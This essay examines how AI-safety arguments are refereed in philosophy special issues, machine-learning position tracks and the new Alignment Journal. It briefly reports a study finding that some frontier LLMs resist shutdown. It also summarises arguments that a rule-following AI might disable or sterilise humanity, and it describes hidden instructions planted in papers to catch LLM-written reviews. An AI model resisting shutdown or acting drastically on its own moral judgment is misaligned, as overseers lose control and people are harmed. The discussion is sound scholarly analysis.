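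Thornley wrote both papers, so his training cannot explain why one consists of theorems and the other of experiments. The questions explain much of the difference, because proof alone cannot show what a training method will produce. His co-authors on the experimental paper may also explain some of it, since he wrote the journal article alone. The influence of referees is hard to isolate. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which proposes a way to turn records of AI agents' work into shutdown tests, lists the grid experiments under the 2025 Technical AI Safety Conference. People at a specialist meeting already know why shutdown matters, whereas a referee at NeurIPS might have asked for larger agents or more realistic tasks. The reports for *Philosophical Studies* are confidential, so readers cannot check which of Thornley's assumptions the referees challenged.

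Researchers have since begun to study shutdown in much more capable systems. *ShutdownMod* also cites a 2026 paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in which Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish report that unfinished tasks lead some frontier LLMs to resist shutdown. An LLM might resist shutdown because it prefers to keep running, as in Thornley's theorems, or because it gives too much weight to the instruction to finish its task.

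## Philosophy special issues on AI safety

One special issue of *Philosophical Studies* contains the papers by Gallow, Neth, Sharadin and Thornley on power-seeking and shutdown, D'Alessandro's on deontology, and Levinstein and Herrmann's on lie detection. Guest editors chose the theme, called for submissions and handled the papers. Much of what outsiders know about how philosophers referee arguments about AI safety therefore comes from one call for papers, and papers submitted to a journal in the ordinary way may fare differently.

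### How a special issue changes review

When a general philosophy journal issues a call for papers on AI risk, it has already decided that the topic belongs in the journal. For *Generative AI Companions* (2026), a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, three guest editors invited papers, due by 1 June 2026, on what chatbot companions are and the moral implications of having a relationship with one. Guest editors usually work on the issue's theme, so they can recognise a familiar argument under a new name and know whom to ask to review a paper. The journal's own editors can in principle overrule them, but journals seldom disclose how often this happens.

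The deadline makes a special issue a little like a conference, since many papers arrive together and the editors can compare them. But guest editors have no meeting to prepare for, so they can move the deadline or allow another round of revision. Gordon (2025), in *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, extended the deadline to 31 October for an issue of *Philosophical Studies* that he edits with David Gunkel.

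### The *Philosophical Studies* issue

According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, submissions to the AI safety issue were due by 1 November 2023. The guest editors were Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, and Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, so together they knew both fields that a paper like Levinstein and Herrmann's requires. Hendrycks founded the center, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and tries to draw more people into the field.

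The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #28* (2023) reports that the special issue received over 30 papers. The print issue came out in July 2025. KB, the national library of the Netherlands, lists 22 papers in it, totaling 584 pages. The shortest are 13 pages and the longest is 51, so the editors evidently did not require a common length. All 22 papers concern AI, and D'Alessandro labels his own copy of his paper as part of the AI safety issue, but a few of the others may not have been submitted to the special issue.

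Judging by their titles, six of the papers are about what values or principles an AI system should follow, and four are about how great the danger from AI is or what form it would take. Three are about shutdown, three about whether advanced agents would be rational or seek power, and three about current language models and machine learning. The remaining papers cover why AI should not replace humanity, whether AI safety conflicts with the welfare of AI systems, and what "AI safety" means.

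The issue opens with a paper on the meaning of "AI safety" that Kirk-Giannini, one of the two guest editors, wrote with Jacqueline Harding. The contents list shows no editors' introduction.

The published papers contain little information about the refereeing. D'Alessandro and Neth each thank two referees, slightly more than the average of 1.7 in the APA survey. The journal accepted D'Alessandro's paper about seven months after the deadline. The editors have not published how many papers they rejected without review or how they chose referees.

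### Four arguments from the issue

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, which asks both what concept people use and what concept would be best to have. They distinguish the manifest concept of AI safety, which researchers believe they follow, from the operative concept, which determines how they apply the term. They argue that many researchers accept a broad concept of AI safety but do not apply it in practice, and that they should. Applying it would lead people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. The boundaries of a field also affect who gets funding and whom politicians consult. The special issue reflects this broad concept only to a small extent. It includes a paper by Rachel Etta Rudolph on bias in machine learning, but most of the other papers are about alignment, advanced agents or catastrophe.

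D’Alessandro asks whether giving an AI good moral principles would make it safe, and recommends putting safety before morality if the two conflict and the stakes are high enough. He gives four reasons:

- People can usually reverse a safety measure, but nobody can reverse extinction.
- What is morally best may not be best overall, since people also have reasons of other kinds, such as their long-term plans.
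- There may be no moral truths, in which case people would still have prudential reasons to protect humanity's future.
- Loyalty to humanity may itself be a moral reason to resist, as Bernard Williams thought it would be if wise and fair-minded aliens decided that the universe would be better without us.

He then looks for dangers in three families of deontology. Moderate deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. This asymmetry leads to the argument against having children, and also to an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that seems to show that everyone should do as little as possible. Even an ordinary act, such as delaying a bus, can slightly change when people conceive children and therefore which people come to exist. Whoever delays the bus has helped to cause everything those people will suffer, while someone who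 does nothing merely allows suffering, which many deontologists consider less bad.

D'Alessandro doesn't accept this argument. He thinks that acts like these do not raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, and that causing harm this way is no worse than allowing it. But his case requires only that an AI could find the argument convincing.

How far such an AI would go to prevent its own future wrongdoing depends on how it interprets its rules. D'Alessandro points out that a rule such as "ensure that you do not kill innocent people" is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI should commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, even if that requires committing one now. An AI that expected people to use it to create 10²³ new beings would then easily choose to disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today. On a stricter reading, the AI must reduce its future wrongs without doing anything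 wrong in the process. It might then rule out killing but conclude that sterilising everyone is permissible.

Contractualists judge acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People would presumably reject a principle that required their extinction, but D'Alessandro suggests that an AI certain of its own principles might dismiss their rejection as unreasonable. This seems weaker than his other objections, because such an AI may be misapplying contractualism. His point about voluntary extinction is better. At least one philosopher has found no obvious contractualist objection to people choosing extinction. If there is none, a very persuasive AI could talk people into it without doing anything that the theory forbids.

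Non-aggregative deontologists deny that more deaths are worse than fewer. Some would toss a coin to choose whom to save, weighted by the number of people on each side. If an AI that followed this rule had to choose between preventing human extinction and preventing the death of half the population, the weights would be two to one, so it would let humanity die out with probability 1/3.

In *AI Safety*, perhaps the most provocative paper in the issue, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safety measures could make a catastrophe worse. They assume that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems will do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before that happens. Similarly, a climber who is bound to fall will fall from higher up if she has good equipment.

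The argument depends heavily on its first assumption, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without safety work an AI system is certain to fail early and do 10 units of harm, while with safety work it will either fail later and do 1,000 units or never fail. If failure is certain, safety work makes the expected harm a hundred times greater. If safety work reduces the probability of failure below 1 percent, the expected harm falls below 10 units and the work is worth doing. Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism, and find obstacles to each. An optimist would deny that failure is inevitable, but would then need a reason to think safety work can make it very unlikely.

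Christian Tarsney's contribution concerns deception and manipulation by generative AI. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another, and he offers new accounts of both deception and manipulation to go with these standards. His paper bears on a question D'Alessandro left open, that of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Under a stricter standard for AI, D'Alessandro's extremely persuasive AI might count as manipulative even if it never lied.

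### The center, its fellows and the guest editors

Several contributors had spent much of 2023 at the center that Hendrycks founded. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) invited philosophers to work on conceptual problems in AI safety from January to August 2023, for a grant of $60,000 plus student fees and housing support. An organiser said in the comments that the fellowship was full-time and that fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to the center for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes.

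According to its *About Us* page, the Center for AI Safety was interested in philosophers because it considered the concepts of AI safety "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and thought philosophers were well placed to clarify them. About a dozen took part, and by the end of 2023 the center credited them with 21 papers, two books, three workshops and the special issue.

Kirk-Giannini was one of the fellows, and the Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* page lists the special issue among his work there. The fellowship's news page also mentions work by D'Alessandro, Gallow, Goldstein, Harding, Long, Sharadin and Thornley, who are first authors on seven of the issue's 22 papers. Seven is an estimate, because some people mentioned on the page may not have been fellows and KB's list leaves out co-authors. If it is right, fellows led about a third of the papers, and most of the fellows,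 counting Kirk-Giannini, had a paper in the issue.

Both guest editors had ties to people who wrote many of the papers they might have to judge. Kirk-Giannini had also written several pieces with Simon Goldstein, the first author of "Shutdown-seeking AI". A machine learning conference would probably have barred him from refereeing Goldstein's paper, because the software that assigns its reviewers excludes close colleagues. Dividing the papers between the two guest editors would not have solved the problem, since Hendrycks ran the organisation that had paid the fellows.

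The center's interest in its reputation is probably a bigger worry than the money itself. The fellowship was due to end before the deadline, so a rejection would not have cost anyone a grant. But an issue with few good papers would have made the fellowship look less successful, and the center listed the special issue among its achievements for 2023 in a newsletter that ended with an appeal for donations.

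Double-blind review offered limited protection, because the editor still knows who the author is and referees could often have found out. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* collects drafts that the fellows posted publicly to get feedback. D'Alessandro, Gallow, Goldstein and Thornley all made drafts public before the deadline, Thornley only eight days before it. Goldstein's draft had the same title as the published paper. People who already followed AI safety research were natural choices as referees, and they may have read some of these drafts with the authors' names on them.

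The documented safeguards are the journal's general policy of anonymous review and the authors' disclosures. D'Alessandro, for example, states that he wrote most of his paper as a fellow, and he thanks the center, its funders and several colleagues there. The obvious further safeguard would have been to have the journal's regular editors handle the fellows' papers and Kirk-Giannini's own. They may have done so, but neither they nor the guest editors seem to have said publicly who decided on each paper.

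The issue shows little sign that the guest editors favoured papers that supported the center's views. Gallow concludes that the usual arguments give weak support to predictions of catastrophe. David Thorstad contributed "Against the singularity hypothesis", and Cappelen and colleagues question the value of safety work itself. In 2023 the center published a paper arguing that natural selection would make AI systems selfish, and the issue includes Maarten Boudry's "The selfish machine?", whose subtitle refers to the "power and limitation" of natural selection in understanding advanced AI. If the editors' ties had any effect, the effect was more likely leniency towards people they knew than hostility to people they disagreed with.

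### An issue about perils and an exchange in print

An earlier special issue, *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the journal *Philosophies*. Its only guest editor was the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wanted papers on subjects from bias and fairness to the control of superintelligent systems. Submissions closed in December 2021, and the journal checked each one before sending it to referees.

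The announcement promised papers from "leading AI Safety researchers", so Yampolskiy may have had particular authors in mind. He also wrote that researchers pay too little attention to safety and security, and that the issue was meant to remedy this. Authors who thought the dangers were exaggerated might have doubted they would get a fair hearing, although he said that contrarian views were welcome. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks chose a more neutral title, and the sceptical papers in their issue suggest that sceptics did submit.

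The journal *Philosophy of AI* has tried something different. Its first volume opens with a target article, on which other philosophers comment in print before the authors reply. In the article, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

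1. Scientific obstacles keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
2. People ban the research that would make them so.
3. Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

Humanity needs only one of these four to succeed. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. But the failures may not be independent. Companies racing each other might both resist a ban and neglect oversight, which would raise the risk above 6 percent.

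One critic says in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that this method is unusual because a decision-maker starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. The critic thinks this helps people divide up the possibilities and reach better-justified probabilities.

Other comments were less favourable. In their replies, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to wipe out humanity. A state can seek power and still care somewhat about the people of other states. They also cite Gallow's criticism of the traditional arguments for instrumental convergence, but regard the question as open.

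Readers can compare these objections with the answers, which they can rarely do with a philosophy referee's report. D'Alessandro's footnotes contain only the objections he chose to mention, in his own words. Critics who write under their own names also get credit for their work and have a reason to be careful. However, the journal has already accepted the article they comment on, so they cannot make the authors repair a bad argument before publication, and the authors have the last word. A published exchange is therefore a useful addition to refereeing but a poor substitute for it. The journal still uses anonymous review elsewhere, and Philosophy of AI's *Call for Papers* asks contributors to a special issue on language and AI to prepare their papers for blind review.

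### Competent referees or a lower bar?

Philosophers can write for many other special issues on AI. CSER's *Synthese Special Issue “Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017) invited papers linking decision theory with work on making AI safe. Ethics and Information Technology's *Large Language Models* (2023) had the same deadline as Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks's issue. A few months later, Lazar's *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies* (2024) announced eight papers in another collection. Faria's *AI, Animals, and the Future* (2025) called for papers for the *Journal of Ethics* on aligning AI with animal welfare. *Philosophical Studies* alone has announced at least four such issues, counting those on robots and companions, so guest editors may handle much of what it publishes about AI.

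The best argument for this arrangement is that guest editors can find referees who know the subject. D'Alessandro's case partly supports this, since his referees clearly knew the literature on deontology. But only one of the six comments he credits to them was about whether anyone could build the system he describes, and none, as far as he reports, was about how developers train AI. Having a machine learning researcher as guest editor does not seem to have led this paper's referees to ask the questions a machine learning referee would ask.

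A special issue might also accept weaker papers. If the issue received at least 31 submissions and published 22, it accepted at most about 71 percent. The rate could be lower, because more papers may have arrived after the center's count. Even 50 percent would be high for philosophy. Ergo's editors desk-reject about two thirds of submissions, so they can accept at most about a third.

A high acceptance rate can have causes other than low standards. Authors who answer a call know that their subject fits, so the editors have fewer papers to reject for being off topic. The fellows had also worked full-time on their papers for months, with experts nearby to criticise their work. And a special issue can grow to 584 pages, while Hayward complains that top journals have so little space that they turn away good papers. But guest editors need enough papers to fill an issue, and once they have announced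 it publicly, they may be reluctant to reject a borderline paper by someone they know.

The complaint that special issues narrow the range of arguments seems stronger to me than the complaint about quality, even though the papers' conclusions vary widely.

The risk is that fellows who talk every day, and referees from the same circle, won't question the assumptions they share. Most of them already model an AI system as an agent with fixed goals, so they are unlikely to ask why it should be modelled that way. The wording of a call for papers can also discourage such questions. 4TU.Ethics' *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots* invites papers on the challenges posed by "the advent of superintelligent robots", so an author who doubts that such robots will ever exist has to argue against the premise of the issue.

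It would be useful to compare special-issue papers with papers that went through ordinary review. *Philosophical Studies* also accepted "A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence", which is not in the July 2025 issue, so the journal can apparently find referees for arguments about AI safety without a special issue. One paper is not enough to tell whether those referees were stricter than the special issue's. Guest editors could provide better evidence by reporting in an introduction how many papers they received, how many they rejected without review, and who handled submissions from their own colleagues.

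## Position paper tracks and the Alignment Journal

A philosopher can send a journal an argument about AI safety at any time, with or without a special issue. Until recently, a machine learning researcher with an argument but no theorem or experiment had fewer options. The conferences' main tracks use review forms that favour experiments and proofs, and a post on an online forum gets no formal review. ICML ran a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. In September 2026, a new publication, the Alignment Journal, began inviting submissions of theoretical and conceptual work on alignment.

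### The first position tracks

In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), who chaired the track, credit Kiri Wagstaff and her team at ICML with inspiring it. ICML has continued its own track. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) cites ICML papers from 2025 whose titles state their claims, such as "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" and "AI agents need authenticated delegation".

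NeurIPS received 657 submissions for its pilot position paper track, and the chairs desk-rejected 140 of them, or 21 percent. They rejected papers if they had trouble understanding the argument, if the title did not reflect it, or if the format was wrong. People screened every paper without AI and checked each rejected paper a second time. The screening was closer to what philosophy editors do than to an ordinary conference desk rejection, because the chairs were partly judging the argument. But they were looking for positions that a broad audience could easily grasp, whereas a philosophy editor considers whether specialists will care.

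Many submissions argued that researchers should adopt the authors' own technical method and offered benchmark results as evidence. Engelhardt and Gorman rejected these as better suited to technical referees. They apologised for explaining their decisions in only a few words, and reinstated a few papers after what they describe as intense debate.

NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of the 496 papers left after desk rejections and withdrawals, about 8 percent, a lower rate than in its other tracks. The chairs wanted to give each accepted author more attention, including new ways of presenting the paper and help with communicating its message. They also rejected some excellent papers because readers would have needed specialised knowledge to discuss them. The chairs might have rejected Gallow's mathematical paper on instrumental convergence for this reason, however good its argument was. With so few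 places, the choice of referees probably mattered even more than in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

Authors in the pilot could not reply to their referees. The chairs cited research suggesting that author responses can be biased and can expose referees to bullying. Instead, authors filled in a survey that asked, among other things, how they would change the paper in response to the reviews, and the area chairs took their answers into account. Authors who suspected misconduct could request a separate investigation, which NeurIPS called adjudication. But the survey worked poorly for conceptual arguments. If a referee accused an author of using "power" in two senses, she could explain herself to the area chair but could not find out whether her explanation satisfied the referee.

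About 35 percent of the referees did not respond, according to NeurIPS (2026). The chairs had promised each paper at least three reviews, so they had to recruit emergency referees, and the decisions came late. As a result, some rejected papers missed the deadlines of other conferences. The chairs had warned their authors by email to prepare to submit elsewhere. The pilot therefore lost one of the main advantages a conference has over a philosophy journal, a fixed decision date.

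### What NeurIPS changed in 2026

The chairs for 2026 were Alex Lu, David Rügamer and Seth Lazar, the philosopher who had announced the collection on normative theory and AI in *Philosophical Studies*. They brought back the discussion between authors and referees and put the track on the same timetable as the rest of the conference. Referees who miss their deadline can now expect NeurIPS to withhold the reviews of their own papers, including papers in other tracks.

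The new criteria are much closer to a philosophy journal's. Authors can support a position with "arguments from reasoning", experiments or a synthesis of the literature, and NeurIPS accepts methods from any discipline. The chairs put more weight on how well authors argue for a position and less on how much discussion it is likely to cause. A position paper should:

- make a central claim that fits into fewer than three sentences
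- show why the topic interests, or should interest, at least part of the NeurIPS community
- argue well, and base any claims about machine learning systems on technical research
- invite discussion and refutation

NeurIPS adds that an urgent position still needs a rigorous argument. This warning is useful to referees of papers about catastrophe, who may be tempted to overlook a weak step if they take the danger seriously.

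Some of the rules on format also help. The title has to state the position, so Neth's "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" would pass and D'Alessandro's "Deontology and safe artificial intelligence" would not. Position papers need no checklist, so their authors avoid several questions about experiments. The papers have the same nine-page limit as other papers, but any section on opposing views must be in the main text, rather than in an appendix that referees may skip, and must answer views that people could really hold. NeurIPS only encourages authors to include such a section, whereas a philosophy referee would probably insist on replies to the strongest objections.

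Authors can also name their paper's main disciplines or methods, which helps the chairs assign referees. This helps a philosopher only if the pool includes other philosophers. In 2025, many people thought the track was biased against technical topics, and the chairs conceded that the referees' expertise might have been unbalanced, so for 2026 they planned to recruit from a pool shared with the other tracks. That probably gave technical papers better referees, but it may have reduced the share of referees who could assess a purely conceptual argument.

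The area chairs come mostly from machine learning too. In *Soliciting self-nominations for area chairs for the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track*, Lu, Rügamer and Lazar (2026) asked for experts from many disciplines. But they generally expected at least two years' experience as a referee or area chair at a conference in machine learning or a related field, and eight to ten peer-reviewed publications. A philosopher without that experience could explain in a text box why she was still qualified.

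### The screen for AI-written papers

Submissions rose to 969 in 2026, and many authors seem to have had an LLM write much of the paper. The track's rules allow authors to use AI in their research but require people to write the final text and limit AI to copy-editing or similar work. NeurIPS (2026) argues that authors who submit AI-generated text leave referees to check it. This burden is especially heavy for conceptual papers, because an LLM can produce a fluent argument without anyone running an experiment, but a referee may have to reconstruct every step to find the one that fails.

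The chairs used Pangram's detection software, which divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. At this setting, 273 papers, or 28 percent, scored 100, compared with 8 percent of the 2025 position papers and 2 percent of a sample of 2026 submissions to the NeurIPS track on evaluations and datasets. As a check, the chairs ran the software on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, held before ChatGPT came out, and all of them scored below 50.

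A few AI-written sentences might get a long window flagged, so the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers that scored at least 90 fell from 43 to 13 percent. But more AI-written papers also went undetected with the shorter windows. Three of the ten position papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write scored below 90.

The chairs then set these thresholds:

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
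|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | None | Rejection, normally without appeal | 77 |
| 80 or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper desk-rejected | Rejection, normally without appeal | 79 |
| 50 or more | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejection, normally without appeal | 22 |
| 80 to 90 | None | Rejection unless the authors showed that they had followed the rules | 123 |

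The first three rows add up to 178 desk rejections, or 18 percent of submissions. The published numbers don't quite match, because if 13 percent of submissions scored at least 90, there would be about 123 such papers, not 77. The chairs may have counted the remaining papers in the second and third rows.

Authors in the last row had until 15 June to send a version history showing that they had worked out the substance before using AI, that AI had added nothing substantive, and that people had checked the result.

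Audits put the screening software's false positive rate below 0.1 percent, which would mean wrongly flagging about one paper in 969. A more serious objection may be that this rate might not apply to text that people wrote and AI then edited, and the rules permit some AI editing. NeurIPS classes translation and heavy line editing as borderline uses, and it admits that authors who use AI responsibly often look the same as those who break the rules.

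The chairs tested the software by taking a passage from each of ten papers and having an LLM edit, rewrite or replace it in various ways. The software flagged none of the permitted uses and flagged the clearly forbidden ones. Ten passages is a small sample, though, and software that wrongly flagged one permitted edit in ten would still pass ten independent tests with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A rejected paper usually had at least 80 percent of its windows flagged, which would be very unlikely to happen by mistake if the errors were independent. But they may not be, because an author who edits one paragraph with an LLM will often edit the others the same way.

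The rule in the second row of the table is harder to defend. It allows an author's conduct on one paper to count against another, so co-authors who had nothing to do with the first paper can have theirs rejected. The appeal process also favours people who write in software that keeps old versions. NeurIPS replies that authors who use AI heavily should document what they do, because referees should not have to work out which authors are honest. It also concedes that researchers disagree substantially about the right policy.

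Referees for the position track had to promise not to write their reviews with AI. NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers across the conference telling LLMs to use certain phrases, to catch referees who gave the papers to chatbots. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, at first rejected one of his assigned papers because he thought its authors had planted the text. He objects to treating referees as suspects. Nihar Shah, who ran a similar check at ICML, defends the method as feasible.

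### Safety papers in the tracks

NeurIPS was due to announce its decisions in September but does not seem to have published final figures for the track, so outsiders cannot yet tell how the new criteria affected the selection. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, which Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) posted the day before the deadline, shows how a safety argument can be adapted to the format. Its title states the position, and its conclusion is a rule that NeurIPS could adopt. They argue that companies routinely withhold what others would need to check whether an advanced AI model is safe to release, so the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce.

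ICML's 2026 papers give a better idea of what referees accept. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that governments and others can use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. They go through the stages at which developers shape a model's behaviour, from choosing the training data to filtering its answers, and match the techniques to actual and possible misuses. The paper won ICML's award for an outstanding position paper, so the conference was willing to honour criticism of safety research.

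*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) uses a method that philosophers will recognise, distinguishing three ideals that machine learning researchers call alignment: doing tasks reliably, showing good social judgement, and not taking over. It argues that progress on one can undermine another. For example, a system that reliably does whatever its user asks might carry out a request that a system with better social judgement would refuse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini asked a similar question about what "AI safety" means in a *Philosophical Studies* paper, so referees in both fields will accept a paper mainly about what a term means.

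Other position papers depend more on data. ICML's *2026 position papers* (2026) include one by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who deny that AI capabilities are growing exponentially. They dispute an analysis by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, partly over the results of fitting S-shaped curves to the same data. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like exponential growth, so a referee needs statistical skill to judge this paper, and training in philosophy would help little.

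*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* advises authors to give readers "something concrete to build on, test against, or contest". A purely conceptual paper can do this, since readers can contest a clearly stated premise. But authors who follow the advice will probably end their papers with a proposal, as Vishwarupe and colleagues do. A warning without a remedy, like D'Alessandro's, is harder to present as a position about what should be done.

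Conference referees could mark down conceptual arguments for having no experiments. The position tracks remove this obstacle, the most obvious one, but do less about the limited time for review. If authors in the NeurIPS position track could only describe their changes, as in the main track, no referee there checked whether a revised argument worked.

### The Alignment Journal's criteria

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of the Alignment Journal, think that no existing venue suits alignment research. An early post on the journal's plans describes traditional journals as slow, expensive, conservative and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. According to the post, machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term improvements in what AI can do, and their referees are rushed and poorly motivated. It adds that workshops filter papers badly and that online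 forums give close scrutiny to only a few popular posts.

The complaints about conferences fit the evidence fairly well, given that ICLR asked referees to review five papers in two weeks. The complaint that journals lack expertise in the literature is less true of philosophy, at least since *Philosophical Studies* published its issue on AI safety. But philosophy journals are slow, and few of their referees could check an experiment on an LLM.

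The Alignment Journal judges papers on three main criteria. A paper must be correct, meaning its claims are worthy of belief. It must offer insight by advancing a principled understanding of intelligent systems. And it must be valuable enough that some alignment researchers should read it before anything else. Strict novelty is not always necessary, so a paper that explains or combines earlier work well can qualify.

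The journal also wants claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem can qualify, and so can "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The claim that advanced AI will tend to seek power is too vague as it stands, because its defenders can redefine "tend" or "power" whenever someone produces a counterexample. Gallow's result about an agent's tendency to keep its desires is precise enough, because a critic could look for an error in the calculation. The critic wouldn't need an experiment, so this standard suits philosophy better than a demand for testable predictions would.

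The standard for correctness is harder to apply. The journal requires arguments to be sound, and philosophers usually call an argument sound only if it is valid and all its premises are true. Referees can check validity, but they will seldom agree that every premise of an interesting argument about future AI is true. A philosophy referee can recommend a paper that defends its conclusion well even if she thinks the conclusion is false. Alignment Journal referees would have to reject such papers if they took the rule literally. They will more likely ask whether the premises are plausible and whether the author is open about her doubts, since the journal also requires serious caveats to appear prominently, for example in the abstract.

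The Alignment Journal's editors welcome negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. This could correct a bias in philosophy and machine learning, where referees often want papers to report success. The editors will desk-reject essays that take a position without making a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They will also decline tests of what AI systems can do or tend to do, unless the tests include a theoretical or conceptual advance.

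The Alignment Journal's scope includes decision theory and moral philosophy, but for now the editors are unlikely to consider papers on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI. D'Alessandro's paper would probably be eligible, but Ball and Hackemann's prize-winning paper on censorship probably would not. The position tracks therefore remain the better choice for that kind of criticism.

### Paying referees and publishing what they think

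The Alignment Journal plans to pay most referees between about $500 and $2,000 per paper. One possible schedule starts with $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this amount for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A referee who submits a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early would get 100 + 20 × 20 + 100 = $600.

The payment schedule could reward haste on short papers. For a ten-page paper, an excellent review earns an extra $300, and so does any review that arrives within a week. Finding an invalid step takes a lot of work, and an editor may not notice if a referee misses one, so some referees would find the speed bonus easier to earn. On longer papers, quality earns more than speed. The journal treats the schedule as an experiment and is prepared to stop paying referees. It expects some disputes over the quality of reviews,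 and notes that some government employees and foreign students cannot accept the money, though they could have it donated.

One referee of each accepted paper will also write a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs, which the journal publishes alongside the author's abstract. The referee should explain the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. If the author objects to the wording and cannot persuade the referees or editors to change it, her only remedy is to withdraw the paper. Referees stay anonymous during review, but the journal plans to publish their names by default once it accepts a paper.

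The organisers tried both ideas in 2025 on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a reviewer abstract. With about 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300, plus the abstract, the cost was around $850 a paper. They had worried that authors and referees would quarrel over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. Referees sent their first reports quickly but were slow to answer follow-up questions after the conference. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid the referees or asked for their views on the scheme, so the trial shows little about whether money improves reviews.

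The reviewer abstracts are more encouraging. Daniel Herrmann, who co-wrote the paper on lie detectors for LLMs, wrote one for a paper by Demski on updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski first defines a fair decision problem, roughly one in which a theory's success depends only on the choices it recommends. A problem in which everyone who believed a certain theory was fined, whatever they did, would be unfair. He then proves that in some fair problems an agent following the updateless theory never strictly prefers to alter itself, provided it trusts itself to follow its own advice.

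In the abstract, Demski criticises earlier proofs for needing strong assumptions. Herrmann warns readers that the new theorems also need strong assumptions, for example that different instances of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. He adds that the definition of fairness may be more useful than the theorems and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals. Philosophy referees often write comments like these, but journals usually keep them confidential. A reader from another field who knew only that the paper had passed review would have to find these assumptions without help.

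Herrmann's reviewer abstract is one of three that the journal chose to show the idea at its best, and other referees may be less thorough. Reviewer abstracts also cover only accepted papers, so if a referee persuades the editors to reject a good paper for a bad reason, outsiders will see no more of her reasoning than they would at a philosophy journal.

### Editors, referees and independence

At least six of the Alignment Journal's eight senior editors work in computer science, mathematics, statistics, engineering or neuroscience. None of these six is a professional philosopher, although Vanessa Kosoy works partly on decision theory. Philosophers could still handle individual papers, because senior editors will usually recruit an action editor to lead the review, much as an area chair does. Until philosophers take on that role, the editor handling a paper on metaethics may have to ask others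 which philosophers to invite as reviewers.

The Alignment Journal has a good way to find unusual referees. Once a paper passes the editors' first check, the journal lists it publicly and anyone can volunteer to review it, including a decision theorist whom no machine learning editor has heard of. An author's friends and people with a grudge can also volunteer, so editors will have to screen them carefully.

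Another drawback of public listing is that readers can work out which papers the journal has rejected, or the authors have withdrawn, because they never appear. Authors must also post a preprint under their own names before they submit, so the referees can easily find out whose work they are judging. Philosophy journals such as BJPS try hard to prevent this. A little-known author may therefore get a less impartial reading at the Alignment Journal, although she avoids having to hide her work for a year.

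The small size of the field creates conflicts of interest too. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the senior editors, is first author of "The Off-Switch Game". If someone submitted a criticism of that paper like Neth's, he would be the obvious editor to handle it but would also have the most reason to resist it. He could pass it to a colleague, and a member of the advisory board may hear complaints against editors. The journal had not yet settled its policy on conflicts of interest in its early plans.

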